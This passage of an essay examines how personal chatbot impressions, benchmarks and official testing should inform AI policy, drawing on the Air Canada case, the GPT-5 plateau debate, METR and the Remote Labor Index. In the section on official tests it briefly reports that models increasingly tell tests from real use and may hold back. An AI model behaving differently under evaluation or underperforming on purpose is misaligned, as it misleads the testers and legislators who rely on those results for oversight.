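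A single chatbot error can also be enough to decide a legal case. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could fly first and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Moffatt kept a screenshot. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. Because the tribunal was deciding what the airline had told this customer, it didn't need to know how often the chatbot was wrong or whether a better model would have got it right.

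People often post screenshots to prove that AI in general is stupid or brilliant. Like the "seventeen" clip, a single screenshot can't show how typical it is.

Personal impressions also compete with other kinds of evidence, which were more powerful in September 2026. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column, describes the reaction in Congress after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Within two days, Senator Chris Murphy was describing a race to build "a death machine", and Senator Ted Cruz, who had argued loudly for beating China in the AI race, was calling for guardrails. Representative Ted Lieu, who had ChatGPT write a congressional resolution on AI in 2023, renewed a call for an AI "kill switch".

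The politicians were responding to an insider's testimony, and the columnists do not suggest that any of them had just had an alarming conversation with a chatbot. Goldman's questions about experts therefore apply here. Coxon had given up a job to speak, which makes a financial motive less likely, and Anthropic's head of alignment science partly agreed with the warning. But most of the politicians had no way to assess the technical case for themselves.

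### The plateau that people saw in August 2025

Everyday impressions were more influential in the argument over GPT-5. OpenAI released the model on August 7, 2025, after Sam Altman had said that using it felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert". Within hours people were posting its mistakes. The sociologist Kieran Healy shared an exchange in which it insisted that "blueberry" has three b's. Five days after the release, the New Yorker published an article by the computer scientist Cal Newport with the title *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*

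Newport's case rested partly on everyday use. He quoted complaints from Reddit and described a YouTuber's side-by-side trials, in which GPT-5 did better than older models at some tasks and worse at others, such as making a birthday invitation. He also made a technical argument that nobody could have reached just by chatting with the models. Companies had made earlier models much better by training them on more data with more computing power, but that method no longer seemed to produce leaps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

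The everyday evidence was misleading for several reasons. On launch day, the part of ChatGPT that chose which model answered each question broke down, and Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Many people had also missed earlier progress in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Altman wrote that before the release, fewer than 1% of free users used one on any given day. People who did use them compared GPT-5 with a strong model only four months old, so they saw a small step. The name also gave both groups reason to expect a leap like the last one.

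Measurements of longer tasks showed no plateau at the time. METR measures software tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its figure was about 5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour and a half for o3 (released in April 2025), and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. This was in line with the trend since 2019 of doubling about every seven months.

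Sceptics got better evidence two months later, in October 2025, when Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as making a video animation or an architectural plan, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%, so people who had said in August that AI was nowhere near replacing freelancers were right.

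In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the same index, more than 16 times the best result of 13 months earlier, so anyone who had concluded that scores would stay low was wrong. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

These results refute the forecast in Newport's title, but they don't settle his narrower point about training methods, because companies may have achieved the later gains in other ways. The sceptics mistook evidence of how well AI performed at the time for evidence of how it would progress. A technology could score 2.5% or write a bad birthday invitation whether it had stalled or was about to improve rapidly.

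### What everyday failures are good evidence for

VandeHei and Allen imagine two people. A mid-career manager uses AI as a search engine and to improve emails, finds it sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive, and doesn't understand the excitement. An Anthropic employee watches new models improve all day, weeks before the public can try them. In their view, the products the manager uses will lead him to underrate both the pace of progress and its dangers. This resembles Karpathy's account of two groups talking past each other.

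Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case on the other side in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI's effects on society depend on how people use it, and that use spreads much more slowly than the technology improves in the laboratory, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in practice. The tool was not a chatbot, but it shows why a developer's own results can't replace evidence from use in hospitals.

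The second side can add that enthusiasts also generalise, from programming to work that software can't check. Even the model that scored 41.3% on freelance work failed on nearly six in ten projects, and somebody has to identify the failures.

The manager and the employee each have good evidence, but for different conclusions. The manager's disappointments are relevant to whether his company should let a chatbot answer customers, and the employee's experience is relevant to whether governments have ten years to prepare or two. The manager would be wrong to dismiss a warning about next year's models because of a bad email, and the employee would be wrong to argue from a mathematical proof that a hospital can stop checking its chatbot.

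### Matching the evidence to the question

| Policy question | Evidence it needs | What one person's conversations add |
|---|---|---|
| Must hospitals check what their billing chatbots tell patients? | How often the product is right when ordinary people use it | Examples of failure, but not how common they are |
| Is a model too dangerous to release? | The most that skilled people can get it to do | Something if it succeeds, almost nothing if it fails |
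| How soon will office work change? | Results from successive models on the same work | One point on a curve |
| Must an airline honour what its chatbot promised? | A record of the conversation | Everything |

The same success rate can support opposite conclusions in the first two rows. A model that succeeds 2% of the time is useless for explaining a bill. But if the task is breaking into a bank's computers, and the attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked, 100 independent attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^100). An official who tried it five times and saw it fail each time might think there was nothing to regulate.

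Small samples are better for showing that a product is unreliable than for showing that it is reliable. Suppose a company says that its benefits chatbot is wrong only 1% of the time, and a member of parliament tries it on 20 real questions from constituents, chosen before seeing any answers. If the company is right, the chance of three or more mistakes is about one in a thousand. Three mistakes would therefore be good grounds for an inquiry, even though the true error rate could be anything from about 3% to 38%. Twenty correct answers would show much less, because a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time would still get all 20 right about one time in eight.

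Measuring a trend in AI competence requires giving successive models the same test. Trends matter most for laws that take years to write. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. A law based on what chatbots could do in October 2025 would have been out of date within a year.

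### Laws that leave the judging to the user

Many chatbot rules require companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI. The AI Act makes providers design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. California requires a notice on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, if a reasonable person could mistake them for human. New York requires such a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that.

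Knowing that a source is an AI can help someone weigh what it says. In the invented figures given earlier, a competent person was four times as likely as an incompetent one to give a fluent explanation, but a competent model was only 1.03 times as likely as an incompetent one. A patient who thinks a hospital's chat window connects her to a billing clerk will apply the first ratio when she should apply the second. A notice that she is talking to an AI will correct this only if she also knows that fluency is weaker evidence of competence in an AI than in a person.

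The notice would add nothing for Ruth, who opened the app herself. In the experiment on warning labels, a plain statement that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference. These laws keep the user from mistaking a chatbot for a person, but she still has to work out how competent it is, which she can't do.

The AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Their makers must state each system's accuracy in the instructions for use. But those instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, so the person whose loan application it assesses may never see them.

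### Official tests and their limits

Governments use specialist tests rather than impressions to assess the most serious risks. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ experts to test leading models, sometimes before public release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the British institute found that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Because its testers know the subject and give successive models the same kinds of task, they can measure both how well models perform at their best and how that changes over time. Non-experts can't see either from their own conversations.

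Their results are still easier to interpret when a model succeeds than when it fails. If testers get a model to carry out an attack, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, somebody with more time, better tools or a cleverer prompt might succeed. Models can also behave differently when tested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it has become more common for them to distinguish tests from real use. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers failed to bring it out, or that the model held back.

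Testing a model by itself also can't show how well ordinary people will do when they use it, as the medical study by Bean and colleagues found. To regulate a health chatbot well, a regulator would need to study patients using it rather than rely on the model's own score, and to repeat the study when the company changed the model.

Legislators are usually novices in this area, so they can't check the institute's work any more than Ruth can check her bill. They have to decide whether to trust the people who did it. Unlike her, they can summon the testers, ask the companies for their records and pay a second team to repeat the tests without seeing the first team's results.
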